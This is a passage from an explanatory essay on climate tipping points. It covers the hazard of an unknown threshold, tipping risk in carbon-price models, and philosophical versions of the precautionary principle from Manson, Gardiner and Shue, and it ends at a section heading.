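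It is also unclear whether the decline of coral reefs has a threshold at all. In 2018 the IPCC projected that reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. A steep decline without any threshold could produce these figures, just as Arctic summer sea ice can disappear without tipping. Hastings and colleagues cite a large analysis of field data which found that ecosystems rarely show a detectable threshold in their response to small changes in forcing. The case for tipping depends on a feedback, such as seaweed spreading over dead coral and preventing young corals from settling. Such a feedback varies from reef to reef with fishing and pollution, both of which the Global Tipping Points Report itself recommends reducing. A single global temperature threshold is therefore at best an average of thousands of local ones.

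Lowering the estimate from 1.5 to 1.2 °C did not protect the claim from refutation in the way Popper warned against. But scientists lowered it after seeing how badly reefs had suffered, so the same damage cannot also serve as an independent test of the new figure. Future observations will provide a better test. If warming stays near 1.4 °C and many reefs regrow between heatwaves, the estimate was too low or there is no threshold. If reefs fail to regrow even where fishing and pollution are under control, the claim will have passed a test that it could have failed. The report also predicts that warming must eventually fall back towards 1 °C to prevent the permanent loss of reefs, which is harder to check.

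## Economic models of an unknown threshold

Expert judgement gives wide ranges for most thresholds, but economists can still use them in calculations. They assume a probability distribution over the range, work out the chance that the next step of warming crosses the threshold, and weigh that chance against the cost of avoiding the step. They have done this since the 1990s, at first with algebra and later with computer models used to calculate a recommended price for carbon emissions.

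### The hazard of the next step

Let F(T) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below a warming of T, and let f(T) be the density, the probability per degree at T. Suppose the planet has warmed to T without crossing the threshold. Then the threshold lies above T, which had a probability of 1 − F(T). The probability that it lies within the next small step, ΔT, is about f(T) × ΔT. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of crossing in that step, given that the planet has not crossed yet. The hazard per degree of warming is therefore

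h(T) = f(T) / (1 − F(T))

In the simplest case, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a lower limit and an upper limit b. The formula then reduces to h(T) = 1 / (b − T), so the hazard depends only on how much of the range is left. If the range runs from 1.5 to 4.0 °C and the planet is at 1.5 °C, the next tenth of a degree is one of 25 left, so it has a 4% chance of containing the threshold. At 3.0 °C only ten are left, so the chance is 10%.

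| Where the threshold may lie | Risk from 1.5 to 1.6 °C | Risk from 3.0 to 3.1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2.75 °C | 0 | Already crossed |
| 1.5 to 4.0 °C | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5 to 5.0 °C | 2.9% | 5% |
| 1.5 to 9.0 °C | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The first three rows have the same midpoint, 2.75 °C. If scientists knew that the threshold was there, going from 1.5 to 1.6 °C would carry no risk of crossing it. If they know only that it is somewhere between 1.5 and 4.0 °C, the same step carries a 4% risk. People who make the threshold argument are right that not knowing where the threshold is can create an immediate risk where a known, distant threshold would not.

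Greater uncertainty about the threshold doesn't always mean greater risk, though. The range from 0.5 to 5.0 °C is nearly twice as wide, yet the risk of the next step falls to 2.9%, because the probability is spread more thinly and some of it covers temperatures that the planet has already passed. Raising only the upper limit, to 9.0 °C, cuts the risk to 1.3%, and the risk approaches zero as the limit rises further. With no upper limit the risk is undefined, because equal probabilities for infinitely many degrees cannot add up to 1.

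Taken literally, the claim that the threshold "could be anywhere" gives no probability of crossing it with further warming. To estimate that risk, a proponent of the threshold argument needs evidence that the threshold is not very far away. For the AMOC, spreading the probability evenly between the 5% and 50% points, as before, gives a risk of about 1.8% for the tenth of a degree of warming after 1.4 °C.

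The formula can also account for doubt that any threshold exists. The risk of the next step falls in proportion to the probability that there is a threshold, and is zero only for someone certain that there is none. Someone who gives even odds to there being no threshold, and otherwise accepts the range from 1.5 to 4.0 °C, should put that risk at 2% instead of 4%. Someone 90% sure that there is none should put it at 0.4%.

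### Comparing the risk with the cost

The rule that Jeffrey used to weigh a probable loss against a cost also works for a single step of warming, with the hazard as the probability. At a risk of 4%, avoiding the step is worthwhile if the loss from crossing the threshold is more than 25 times the cost of avoiding the step. The loss has to be about 75 times the cost at 1.3%, and 250 times at the critic's 0.4%. If crossing would cost the world $50 trillion (an invented figure), avoiding a step with a 4% risk is worth up to $2 trillion, and avoiding one with a 1.3% risk up to about $670 billion. Any ordinary harm from the step adds to the value of avoiding it.

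*Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019) models a decision-maker who gains from adding to a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, but may set off a catastrophe at each level not reached before. The stock should rise until the gain from a further increase equals the hazard times the damage. If it has already passed that point without a catastrophe, the best policy is often to hold it where it is. Raising it further is too risky, and lowering it gives up gains without adding safety, because the levels already reached have turned out to be harmless.

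That result partly supports the argument that an unknown threshold calls for urgent action, since it can justify stopping warming at once, even at an unremarkable temperature. But it depends on the catastrophe arriving as soon as the threshold is crossed, so that if no catastrophe has happened, the threshold has not been crossed.

### Learning by warming

If tipping were visible at once, each rise in temperature that did not cause it would rule out part of the range where the threshold might lie. If warming is 1.5 °C and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from there to 4.0 °C, there is a 60% chance that it lies below 3.0 °C. If the planet then reaches 2.5 °C without tipping, that chance falls to 33%, because less warming remains before 3.0 °C. But the risk from the next tenth of a degree rises from 4% to 6.7%, because the threshold must now lie in a narrower range.

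The warming so far shows that the threshold was not in the range already passed, so critics who cite it as proof of safety are partly right. But it shows that the next step is safer than the last one only if it also raises the probability that there is no threshold, or that the threshold is very far away.

A delay between crossing the threshold and the tipping event removes much of this learning. Suppose that warming quickly rises from 1.5 to 2.0 °C, with a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and that the tipping event follows a crossing after a random delay averaging 100 years. After ten years without the event, the chance that warming has crossed the threshold is still 18%. It falls to 8% after a century and to about 1% after three centuries.

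Liski and Salanié compare the problem to skating on thin ice, where the skater enjoys going farther from the shore. When the ice begins to crack, the skater can still turn back, and the accident is worse the farther out the skater is when the ice gives way. With such a delay, a skater who has gone out fast may do best to come back some distance, wait, and go out again if the ice holds. The best policy depends on how fast the stock rose as well as on its current level. A world that has warmed quickly has more reason to cool down for a while than one that reached the same temperature slowly.

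Delay can also encourage risk, because economists discount future losses. In Liski and Salanié's model, a loss that comes after a random delay counts for α / (α + δ) of its full size, where 1/α is the average delay in years and δ is the yearly discount rate. Economists disagree about the rate. According to Cai's (2020) review of the field, *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, William Nordhaus discounted people's welfare at 1.5% and Nicholas Stern, for ethical reasons, at 0.1%.

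| Average delay | Share of the loss that counts at 1.5% | Share that counts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 40% | 91% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 50% |

For an ice sheet that takes a thousand years to collapse, moving from Nordhaus's discount rate to Stern's makes avoiding the threshold eight times as valuable, while cutting the upper limit of the range of possible thresholds from 9.0 to 4.0 °C only triples the hazard of the next step of warming. Two people could therefore agree about how the ice sheet will behave and still disagree about how urgent action is, because they value the distant future differently.

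### Threshold or pressure

Economists model the risk of climate tipping in two ways. In the first, a higher temperature makes tipping more likely in any given year, whether or not the temperature is still rising. In the second, which Liski and Salanié call the threshold approach, tipping occurs at a fixed but unknown level, and the risk comes only from going higher than ever before.

The difference matters most once warming stops. In a threshold model without delay, a planet that stays at 2 °C forever faces no further risk. In a pressure model, it faces the same risk every year. Cai, Judd and Lontzek, whose results come below, set the yearly chance of tipping at

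p = 1 − exp(−λ × (T − T₀))

where T₀ is the temperature at which the risk begins and λ is 0.0035 in their main case. Two degrees above T₀, the chance is 0.7% a year, which adds up to about 50% over a century. A government that believes in a fixed threshold can be content to stop the warming, but one that believes in pressure has a reason to reverse it.

Cai favours the pressure approach and helped to develop one of the main models that use it. He objects that in Lemoine and Traeger's threshold model, the best known, the hazard falls to zero whenever the temperature stops rising. A very hot world with a steady temperature would then be safe, while a cool world that warmed slightly would be in danger. He also points out that real temperatures go up and down from year to year, and that warming may have tipped some ice sheets already. Lemoine and Traeger had an answer to the point about yearly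 fluctuations. The variable that crosses their threshold leaves them out and rises smoothly to a peak before falling, so it never warms through the same range of temperatures twice.

Neither approach is clearly right. In the pressure model, a century at 2 °C without tipping does not lower the next year's risk, so there is no learning. The threshold model allows too much learning, because it treats every level already reached as proven safe. Neither model accounts for an AMOC that survives slow warming but not fast warming, as happened in the CESM simulations.

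### What tipping does to the price of carbon

Integrated assessment models are computer models that combine the economy with the climate. The most widely used is DICE, which Nordhaus developed. It treats the world as a single economy whose output causes emissions. These cause warming, which reduces output. The model calculates the balance of consumption, investment and emissions cuts that leaves people best off over time. It also calculates the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more ton. A tax of that size would make emitters pay for the harm.

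The standard version of DICE has no tipping points. *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth* (Keller, Bolker and Bradford, 2004) added a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation to a model of economic growth, along with uncertainty and learning. In this model, significant cuts in emissions could be worthwhile even to avoid or delay quite small damage from the collapse. But uncertainty about the damage and about the carbon dioxide level that triggers the collapse could reduce the cuts worth making in the near term.

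Spending to avoid a threshold may achieve less per dollar when its location is unknown. Stopping just short of a known threshold avoids disaster entirely, while the same effort only lowers the chance of disaster if people don't know where the threshold is. *Limited Predictability of a THC Shutdown* (2005), another study of the Atlantic circulation, found that not knowing the threshold had minimal costs under the standard settings of growth models.

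Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, used the hazard formula to build an unknown threshold into DICE. The threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between the warming already reached and 4.27 °C, and the decision-maker learned from each step of warming that did not cross it. Tipping either raised the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C, or made the oceans and forests that absorb carbon dioxide 25%, 50% or 75% less effective.

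The best carbon tax for 2015 was about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide without tipping. It rose to $13.50 with the most severe version of the first kind of tipping and $14 with the most severe version of the second. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), stresses that the effect grew over time. Peak warming fell from 3.3 °C to 2.8 °C in the most cautious case.

On the range that Lemoine and Traeger assumed, the threshold has about a 58% chance of lying between the warming of 2005 and that lower peak of 2.8 °C, so the best policy in their model is more likely than not to cause tipping. In the model, even this risk does not justify drastic cuts, because the resulting loss is modest and spread over a long future. *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), also by Lemoine and Traeger, concluded that making the decision-maker especially averse to unknown probabilities raises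 the best tax, "but only by a small amount".

### Where the fivefold increase came from

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) found a much larger number in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*. They used the pressure approach, and their tipping event unfolded in stages over an average of 50 years. It eventually cost the world about 5% of its output each year, though they treated this final cost as uncertain. They ran the model 10,000 times and found a 75% chance that tipping would not start before 2150. Yet the social cost of carbon for 2005 was $189 per ton of carbon, about five times the $38 from a run without tipping.

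The $38 and $189 runs differ in more than tipping. The first uses the same assumptions as DICE about how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. In the second, people are much readier to consume less today so that their richer descendants can consume more, and this raises the social cost of carbon to $94 even without tipping. The change in preferences therefore multiplies the price by about 2.5, and the tipping risk then doubles it. A revised version, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017), compares runs with the same preferences and finds $188 with tipping and $94 without.

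In the 2015 version, tipping also raises the carbon price under DICE's preferences, from $37 per ton of carbon to between $48 and $55, depending on how much people dislike risk. Per ton of carbon dioxide, the price rises from about $10 to between $13 and $15. Lemoine and Traeger got nearly the same figures for 2015 using a different hazard and a different kind of damage. The models agree more closely than their headline figures suggest when they use the same preferences.

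Cai, Judd and Lontzek showed that a tipping risk raises the carbon price by more than the extra damage would explain. Without any cuts in emissions, tipping adds at most 40% to total damage, and not until late in the next century, but it raises the price for 2005 by 60%. They explained the difference as a demand for insurance. Ordinary warming in their model takes a share of output, so the loss is largest when people are rich. Losses from tipping depend little on how well the economy is doing, so preventing them is worth more, and the model discounts them at 2.4% a year instead of 3.7%.

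With preferences held fixed, the carbon price ranged from $112 to $462 per ton depending on the assumed speed, likelihood and severity of tipping. The lowest price was only a fifth above the price without tipping. In the 2015 version, making economic growth uncertain as well lowered the price from $189 to $125. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai and Lontzek (2019) kept the general conclusion that both kinds of risk matter substantially.

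The price also falls sharply once tipping has started, because it can no longer be prevented. This counts against the argument that the world may already have crossed a threshold and must therefore act more urgently. But where there are several tipping elements, one can make another more likely to tip. If the Greenland ice sheet tips first, for example, the AMOC becomes more likely to collapse. In a model with five elements that Cai describes, the price rises nearly eightfold and can go up after the first one tips. Cai reports that several studies without such interactions found small effects, including Nordhaus's study of the Greenland ice sheet and a study of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

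In 2021 the economists Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner combined the economic research on eight tipping elements in a single model. Together the eight raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a one in ten chance of more than doubling it. Steve Keen and several co-authors objected that the estimated damage was too small to reconcile with climate science, since the model put the loss from tipping at about 1.4% of consumption even at 6 °C of warming. Dietz and his colleagues replied that their estimates were informative, though probably a lower bound. Both could be right, because the 25% covers only the effects that economists have managed to model.

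| Model | Price without tipping | Change with tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger, severe tipping | $10 per ton of CO₂ | Up 35 to 40% |
| Cai and colleagues, preferences as in DICE | About $10 per ton of CO₂ | Up 30 to 50% |
| Cai and colleagues, other preferences | About $26 per ton of CO₂ | Doubles |
| Five interacting elements, described by Cai | – | Nearly eightfold |
| Dietz and co-authors, eight elements | – | Up 25% |

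All five rows point in the same direction, which is some evidence that possible tipping points justify a higher carbon price, but the size of the increase varies. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) therefore advises readers to treat the increase as a precautionary motive rather than a "universal numerical multiplier". *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024), which borrows methods for valuing financial assets, found that the risk of high long-term damage supports stringent near-term emissions cuts under a variety of assumptions.

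Most of these prices are also calculated as if one planner governed the whole world. In *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport*, Cai, Brock and colleagues (2019) divided the world into a northern region and a tropical and southern one. The best carbon taxes for the regions were much lower when each acted in its own interest than when they cooperated. The best price for the world can therefore be higher than any government has reason to charge on its own.

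Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, rejects this kind of modelling altogether. In *Treading Thin Air*, an essay on uncertainty and climate change, Mann (2023) quotes him as saying that the models' damage functions, the equations that turn warming into lost output, are "made up out of thin air". Since the probability distributions are arbitrary too, Pindyck thought that running the models thousands of times with different values taught people nothing. His criticism is a strong objection to any particular price, but a weaker one to results that hold across many assumptions, such as the finding that the hazard falls as the range widens, which needs no damage function.

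Pindyck's work also gives little support to critics of the threshold argument. If nobody knows how large the damage would be, a tax of zero rests on a guess about it, just as a high tax does.

### Two meanings of uncertainty

Economists also disagree about whether uncertainty by itself is a reason to act. In 2006 Tyler Cowen wrote that he didn't much trust climate models, but that uncertainty about the final effects "gives us more to worry about, not less", because he was worried about the worst cases. Bryan Caplan answered in a 2009 Econlib post that if you are only 50% sure your car's transmission is broken, you have less reason to replace it than if you are certain. Global warming sceptics often reason this way, and Caplan thought the reasoning was sound.

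He also thought Cowen's reasoning was sound, and that the two sides meant different things by "uncertainty". Uncertainty about whether there is a problem lowers its expected severity and is a reason to do less, while a wider spread of possible outcomes around the same expected severity is a reason to do more.

Cowen's kind of argument also requires that harm grow faster than its cause. If harm increases with the square of warming, for example, a guaranteed 3 °C of warming does 9 units of harm, while an even chance of 2 °C or 4 °C does 10 on average, although the average warming is the same. If harm grew in proportion to warming, the two would be equally bad, at least to someone who doesn't mind risk.

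An unknown threshold involves both kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about whether the AMOC has a threshold is Caplan's first kind, and halving the probability that it exists halves the hazard. Doubt about where the threshold lies is closer to Cowen's kind, and it can raise the hazard today from zero to 4%. This second doubt doesn't fit either kind exactly, because spreading the possible thresholds more widely can also lower the hazard. People who say that uncertainty is a reason for action need to specify which uncertainty they mean and how much of it there is.

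One reader of Caplan's post, stephen, mocked what he took to be the believers' argument. He wrote that they build a model on strong assumptions and call for action whether or not it is realistic. His criticism applies to anyone who treats every flaw in a model as a reason for alarm. If a model is unreliable, the truth may be milder than its prediction as easily as worse, so the flaw supports more action only if the worse possibilities matter more. Another reader, John Thacker, added that people face several possible catastrophes. Uncertainty about which one will happen might favour general wealth and technology, which help against all of them, over spending everything on one.

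Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate whose work on neighbourhoods helped give tipping points their name, noted during George W. Bush's presidency that the administration treated uncertainty as a reason to postpone costly action on climate. He pointed out that governments almost never reason that way about terrorism, inflation or vaccination, where they follow an insurance principle and take measured action in advance if serious damage is likely enough. He was equally critical of forbidding anything until someone guarantees that it is safe. He thought people should weigh the costs, benefits and probabilities as well as they can, without becoming obsessed with extreme cases.

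Schelling applied this to the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse he called the most terrifying consequence of warming that anyone had identified. He read the research as showing that collapse within the century was unlikely, though uncertain. He wanted neither to wait until the uncertainty was gone nor to act as though collapse were certain. He also thought it made no sense for governments to agree yet on a final ceiling for greenhouse gases, because nobody knew how much warming a given ceiling would cause. His position supports some action against an unknown threshold, and more as evidence of the danger grows. Like the hazard formula, it requires at least a rough probability, so it offers little guidance to someone who claims to have none.

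### When the loss has no limit

Schelling's advice not to become obsessed with extreme cases assumes that they add a limited amount to the total expected loss, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that they might not. His dismal theorem concerns risks with "fat tails", in which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Under certain conditions, the expected loss from such a risk is infinite, and so is the amount that society should be willing to pay to reduce it.

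Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In one standard version, the extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time income halves. Suppose a climate catastrophe may cut income to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, without end.

- If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, its contribution to the value of a saved dollar is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 times the previous one. The contributions shrink and add up to a finite total.
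- If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, its contribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the previous one. The contributions grow, and the total is infinite.

In the second case, the calculation depends entirely on disasters so extreme that nobody has any evidence about them. Weitzman thought this applied to climate change, because the uncertainties multiply at every step from emissions to temperature to human welfare. According to Mann, Weitzman said his work pointed towards a "generalised precautionary principle".

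Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which the tail is fat enough, people dislike large losses strongly enough, and society can't learn what is happening and correct its course in time. He also objected that the same reasoning would apply to many other remote risks, which people don't pay unlimited amounts to avoid. Putting a limit on the loss removes the infinity, but then the limit determines the answer. In the second case above, limiting the loss to five halvings of income instead of ten makes the total about 30 times smaller.

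Cai, Judd and Lontzek avoided the problem by using bounded distributions. They argued that the probabilities of extreme events are so hard to estimate that arguments based on them are less persuasive, and that their own model produced a high carbon price from a harmful but not catastrophic event. Such an event is a better basis for policy because someone can check whether a loss of 5% is plausible.

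The dismal theorem seems to make any chance of disaster decisive, but it does not by itself justify action on the grounds that a nearby threshold "cannot be ruled out". If the threshold could be anywhere, the hazard is zero in the limit, and if the loss could be of any size, its expected value is infinite. Zero times infinity has no definite value, so the argument cannot support any conclusion until someone limits where the threshold could be, how large the loss could be, or both.

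### The value of waiting

A critic may accept that the hazard is real and still prefer to wait for better information. When a decision is hard to reverse, keeping the choice open has a benefit that economists call option value. If governments replace their power stations now and then learn that the threshold is at 6 °C, they cannot get the money back. But emitting now also closes off a choice, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, making the warming hard to reverse.

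Suppose that cutting emissions costs 10, crossing the threshold would cost 50, and there is a 30% chance that the threshold is near enough to matter. Cutting now always prevents the crossing. Governments could also wait ten years, find out whether the threshold is near, and cut only if it is. The cost of waiting depends on whether a cut would still prevent the crossing by then.

| Policy | Expected cost |
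|---|---|
| Never cut | 15 |
| Cut now | 10 |
| Wait and learn, if late cuts always work | 3 |
| Wait and learn, if late cuts work half the time | 10.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then cut, if late cuts work half the time | 17.5 |

Waiting is the best policy if a late emissions cut works more than about 53% of the time and the ten years bring a clear answer. Without a clear answer, waiting only postpones the decision and lowers the chance of success.

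Research on timing is consistent with the toy example. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) modelled a government that gradually learns how costly a pollutant will be. The government should wait until it is more certain if the pollutant disappears quickly, but act on weaker evidence if it lingers. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* describes the same trade-off for the climate, where fast learning and a slow climate favour waiting, while slow learning and fast tipping favour early action. It reports that in models with realistic settings the irreversibility of emissions usually outweighs the benefit of waiting, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

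How quickly people can learn about a threshold matters a great deal and varies between tipping elements. Scientists are already learning about warm-water reefs, partly by watching them die, but detecting even a decline in the AMOC may take decades. People would learn more from further warming, but only by taking the risk they want to avoid. A critic who wants to wait for proof about the AMOC needs to explain what could provide it in time for a late emissions cut to work.

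Waiting for cheaper ways to cut emissions is easier to defend, since technology can improve without anyone learning more about the ocean. But it improves faster with funded research. Schelling wanted governments to fund work on energy, on capturing carbon dioxide and on reflecting sunlight, because private firms would not collect all the benefits. Cai, Judd and Lontzek made a related case for research on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which may take decades to produce anything useful. They argued that governments should judge this research by its value in futures where the danger turns out to be great, not by its average return, because it would be useful mainly in those futures.

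## Rules for acting when probabilities are missing

Economists have to assume a probability for the threshold to calculate what avoiding it is worth. Some philosophers think that for certain dangers any such number is a guess, and that people may have to act without one. The rules they propose are mostly versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people may or must act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sorts these versions into rules for action, which the threshold argument requires, rules about evidence and rules about procedure.

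A rule for acting without probabilities has to cover a collapse of the AMOC without covering every imaginable disaster, and philosophers have found such a rule hard to write.

### Why a mere possibility is not enough

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle tend to have the same three parts, which can each vary: a kind of harm, a level of knowledge about it, and a remedy. The version he called the catastrophe principle requires only that a catastrophe be possible. Anyone who argues for emissions cuts solely because a nearby threshold cannot be ruled out is relying on this version.

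Manson compared the catastrophe principle with Blaise Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that believers give up little and may gain an infinite reward, so belief in God is the better bet even if God probably doesn't exist. The standard reply is that there may be another god who punishes exactly that belief. Both choices then carry a possible infinite loss, and the wager gives no reason to prefer either. The catastrophe principle has the same defect. Steep emissions cuts might cause a slump that leads to a world war and the end of civilisation. Nobody can show that this is impossible either, so the principle requires people both to cut emissions and not to.

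Finite rewards can cause similar trouble to infinite ones, as Bostrom (2009) shows in *Pascal's mugging*. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres and promises to bring back more. Pascal thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the man will keep his promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal allows one chance in ten quadrillion that the man has them and will use them as promised. The mugger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days of life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

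Pascal's earlier refusal was sounder. A promise can become less believable as it grows, so he was wrong to settle on a probability before the mugger chose the reward. Someone who says that crossing a threshold could end civilisation, so even a tiny chance of it is decisive, invites the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect because the damage from an AMOC collapse depends on how the ocean works, whereas the mugger can promise any amount.

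In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to strong precaution, which requires regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He wrote that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, doing nothing and everything in between all create risks. For example, a country that closes its nuclear plants for fear of an accident may burn more coal.

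Even if strong precaution forbids everything, many people find it useful. Sunstein thought this was because they look at only some of the risks. They give more weight to losses from the present state of affairs than to benefits they never receive, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. They also notice dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how probable those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. He still thought it sensible to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, much as people buy smoke alarms.

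These objections defeat a rule that treats any conceivable danger as a reason to act. The revised versions also require evidence that the danger is real, but they differ on what that evidence should be.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Stephen Gardiner's 2006 repair begins with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose two climate policies lead to the following losses, in invented units.

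| Policy | Threshold far away | Threshold near |
|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions deeply | 10 | 12 |
| Carry on as now | 0 | 1,000 |

Maximin favours the cut because its worst outcome is a loss of 12, while the worst outcome of carrying on is a loss of 1,000. Applying the rule doesn't require the probability that the threshold is near. But maximin would still favour the cut if the loss of 1,000 were only 13, and people would then lose 10 in the likely case to save 1 in the unlikely one. The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of objection with the example of a man who turns down a good job in Chicago for a dull one in New York, because taking the good one means flying and the plane might crash.

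The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, accepted that it is usually a poor rule. He defended it for one special choice, in which people pick the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Gardiner looked for the features that make maximin reasonable there, and limited his principle to cases that share them:

1. People lack information about the probabilities, or have reason to discount it sharply.
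2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

With a loss of 13 in the table, the third condition fails, because someone who can accept a loss of 12 can presumably accept 13. In Harsanyi's example, the first condition fails because the man has good statistics on air safety, and the second fails because he cares a great deal about the better job. The fourth condition excludes the mugger's case.

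The first and fourth conditions seem to conflict. If people know nothing about how probable an outcome is, they cannot tell that it is realistic. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts this objection, which he takes from the philosopher Dominic Roser, and answers it by reinterpreting the first condition to require only that probabilities be unclear, not absent. A scientist who can only put the chance of an ice-sheet collapse between 1 and 18% has enough evidence to call it realistic but too little to calculate with.

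That reading fits the AMOC, whose threshold experts can place only within a wide range. It also makes Gardiner's principle temporary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes assuming the worst because people can't assign sharp probabilities from giving bad outcomes extra weight even when they can. Gardiner's first condition limits his principle to cases where probabilities are missing. If scientists established a 10% chance of collapse, the principle would no longer apply, and people would have to weigh that chance against the cost.

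Roser and the philosopher Martin Peterson also objected that the principle makes everything depend on where the line for "realistic" falls, since a danger just above it can decide the policy while one just below it is ignored. Hopster replies that the line is vague but has clear cases on both sides. That is a fair defence of most uses of the principle, but it helps less with the claim that an AMOC threshold lies within the next few tenths of a degree. That claim is close to the line, and two careful people could read the same evidence for it differently.

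### A known mechanism and accumulating conditions

Henry Shue proposed a more definite test for whether a danger is real. The conditions, which he first published in 2010, are set out again by Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*. People should act promptly and vigorously when all of these hold:

- **Massive loss.** The possible losses are massive.
- **Threshold likelihood.** The likelihood is significant, even if nobody can put a precise number on it, because scientists understand the mechanism well and the conditions for it to operate are accumulating.
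- **Non-excessive cost.** Prevention does not cost too much.

"Threshold" here means a minimum level of likelihood, not a tipping threshold. Once a danger reaches that minimum, Shue would ignore its probability. He stressed that an unknown probability is not the same as a small one. Because the probability of a terrible loss could be high, he argued that people should push it as close to zero as they can, until further prevention becomes too expensive or good evidence shows that the danger is slight.

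Shue called threshold likelihood the "anti-paranoia requirement", and it excludes Pascal's mugger and most invented disasters. Without it, one could say of any imagined disaster that its probability might be high. For the AMOC, Shue pointed to melting ice that freshens the ocean, a mechanism that scientists understand and that has disrupted the circulation before.

Shue's test shows that a danger is real, but not that it is close. Every tenth of a degree of warming adds to the conditions for an AMOC collapse, and this would be just as true if the threshold were 8 °C. To explain why a real danger can also be urgent, Shue added the idea of a time of last opportunity. The last chance to prevent a disaster can come decades or centuries before the disaster, and people may not notice it passing. His example was the West Antarctic ice sheet. He read research from 2014 as showing that its collapse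 was already irreversible, although most of it would take another two or three centuries. Many scientists would say only that the ice sheet may have passed its threshold.

People may not know whether this is their last opportunity to prevent some disaster. Shue thought that cutting emissions earlier than necessary, and so doing more for later generations than they were owed, would be a much easier mistake to bear than missing the last opportunity and committing those generations to a catastrophe. The reasoning works only if the cuts are affordable. It also supports cuts every year, in 1990 as much as in 2040, unless something shows that the last opportunity has passed or that the danger was slight. It therefore gives a government tempted to wait a useful reason never to put off action, but no information about when the deadline falls.

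Shue also argued that people can prevent a disaster without knowing everything that causes it, as long as they can remove one necessary condition. If a friend only punches people who call him fat, you can avoid a punch by not mentioning his weight, even if you don't understand his moods. Shue thought the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide was a necessary condition for several climate disasters, so stopping it was the best strategy against all of them.

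The analogy fits the AMOC only loosely. The circulation seems to have weakened at the start of the Younger Dryas without human emissions, so a rise in carbon dioxide is not strictly necessary. Carbon dioxide has also already risen a long way and would stay high after emissions stopped, whereas a remark about someone's weight is either made or not. Shue allowed that the condition might not be strictly necessary, and the practical advice still holds in a weaker form, because less carbon dioxide reduces the push on each of these systems.

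### How much is too much to ask

The condition about cost is important, and its meaning is open to dispute. Shue held that everyone has some basic rights that nobody may ask them to give up, however many others would benefit. He set no other general limit on cost, because he thought emissions cuts were nowhere near one. He cited a 2015 Citigroup report, which found that a low-carbon path would have a limited extra cost and was likely to save money in the end. He also denied that earlier generations' failure to act reduces how much the present generation can be asked to bear. If two children are drowning and the other bystander walks off, you should save both if you safely can, even though that is more than your fair share.

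Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, another philosopher who defends precaution against catastrophe, thinks cost should be considered later, when people decide how to carry out the principle. Shue replied that he was stating conditions sufficient to require action, and that it would be unreasonable to require action without considering its cost.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), who used to hold a position much like Shue's, raise a more serious challenge in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. They doubt there is a cheap way to cut emissions quickly. Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement causes 31% of greenhouse-gas emissions, more than generating electricity does. Much of the world eats food grown with fertiliser made from natural gas. Fossil fuels deliver 500 to 10,000 watts per square metre of land, against 5 to 20 for solar power and 1 or 2 for wind, which makes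 it harder to supply a growing city with renewable energy.

Steigleder and colleagues also object that Rawls imagined a single chooser facing two clearly defined options, whereas climate policy involves many actors in different positions. A poor country that cannot rely on others to cut emissions might best protect its people by getting richer, perhaps by burning cheap coal, although it would be disastrous if every country did so. Their argument shows that "cut emissions quickly" is too vague to pass a test on cost. It gives much weaker support to the claim that no specific cut would pass. For example, a government could replace coal power stations long before it cuts emissions from fertiliser.

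### A precaution that passes its own test

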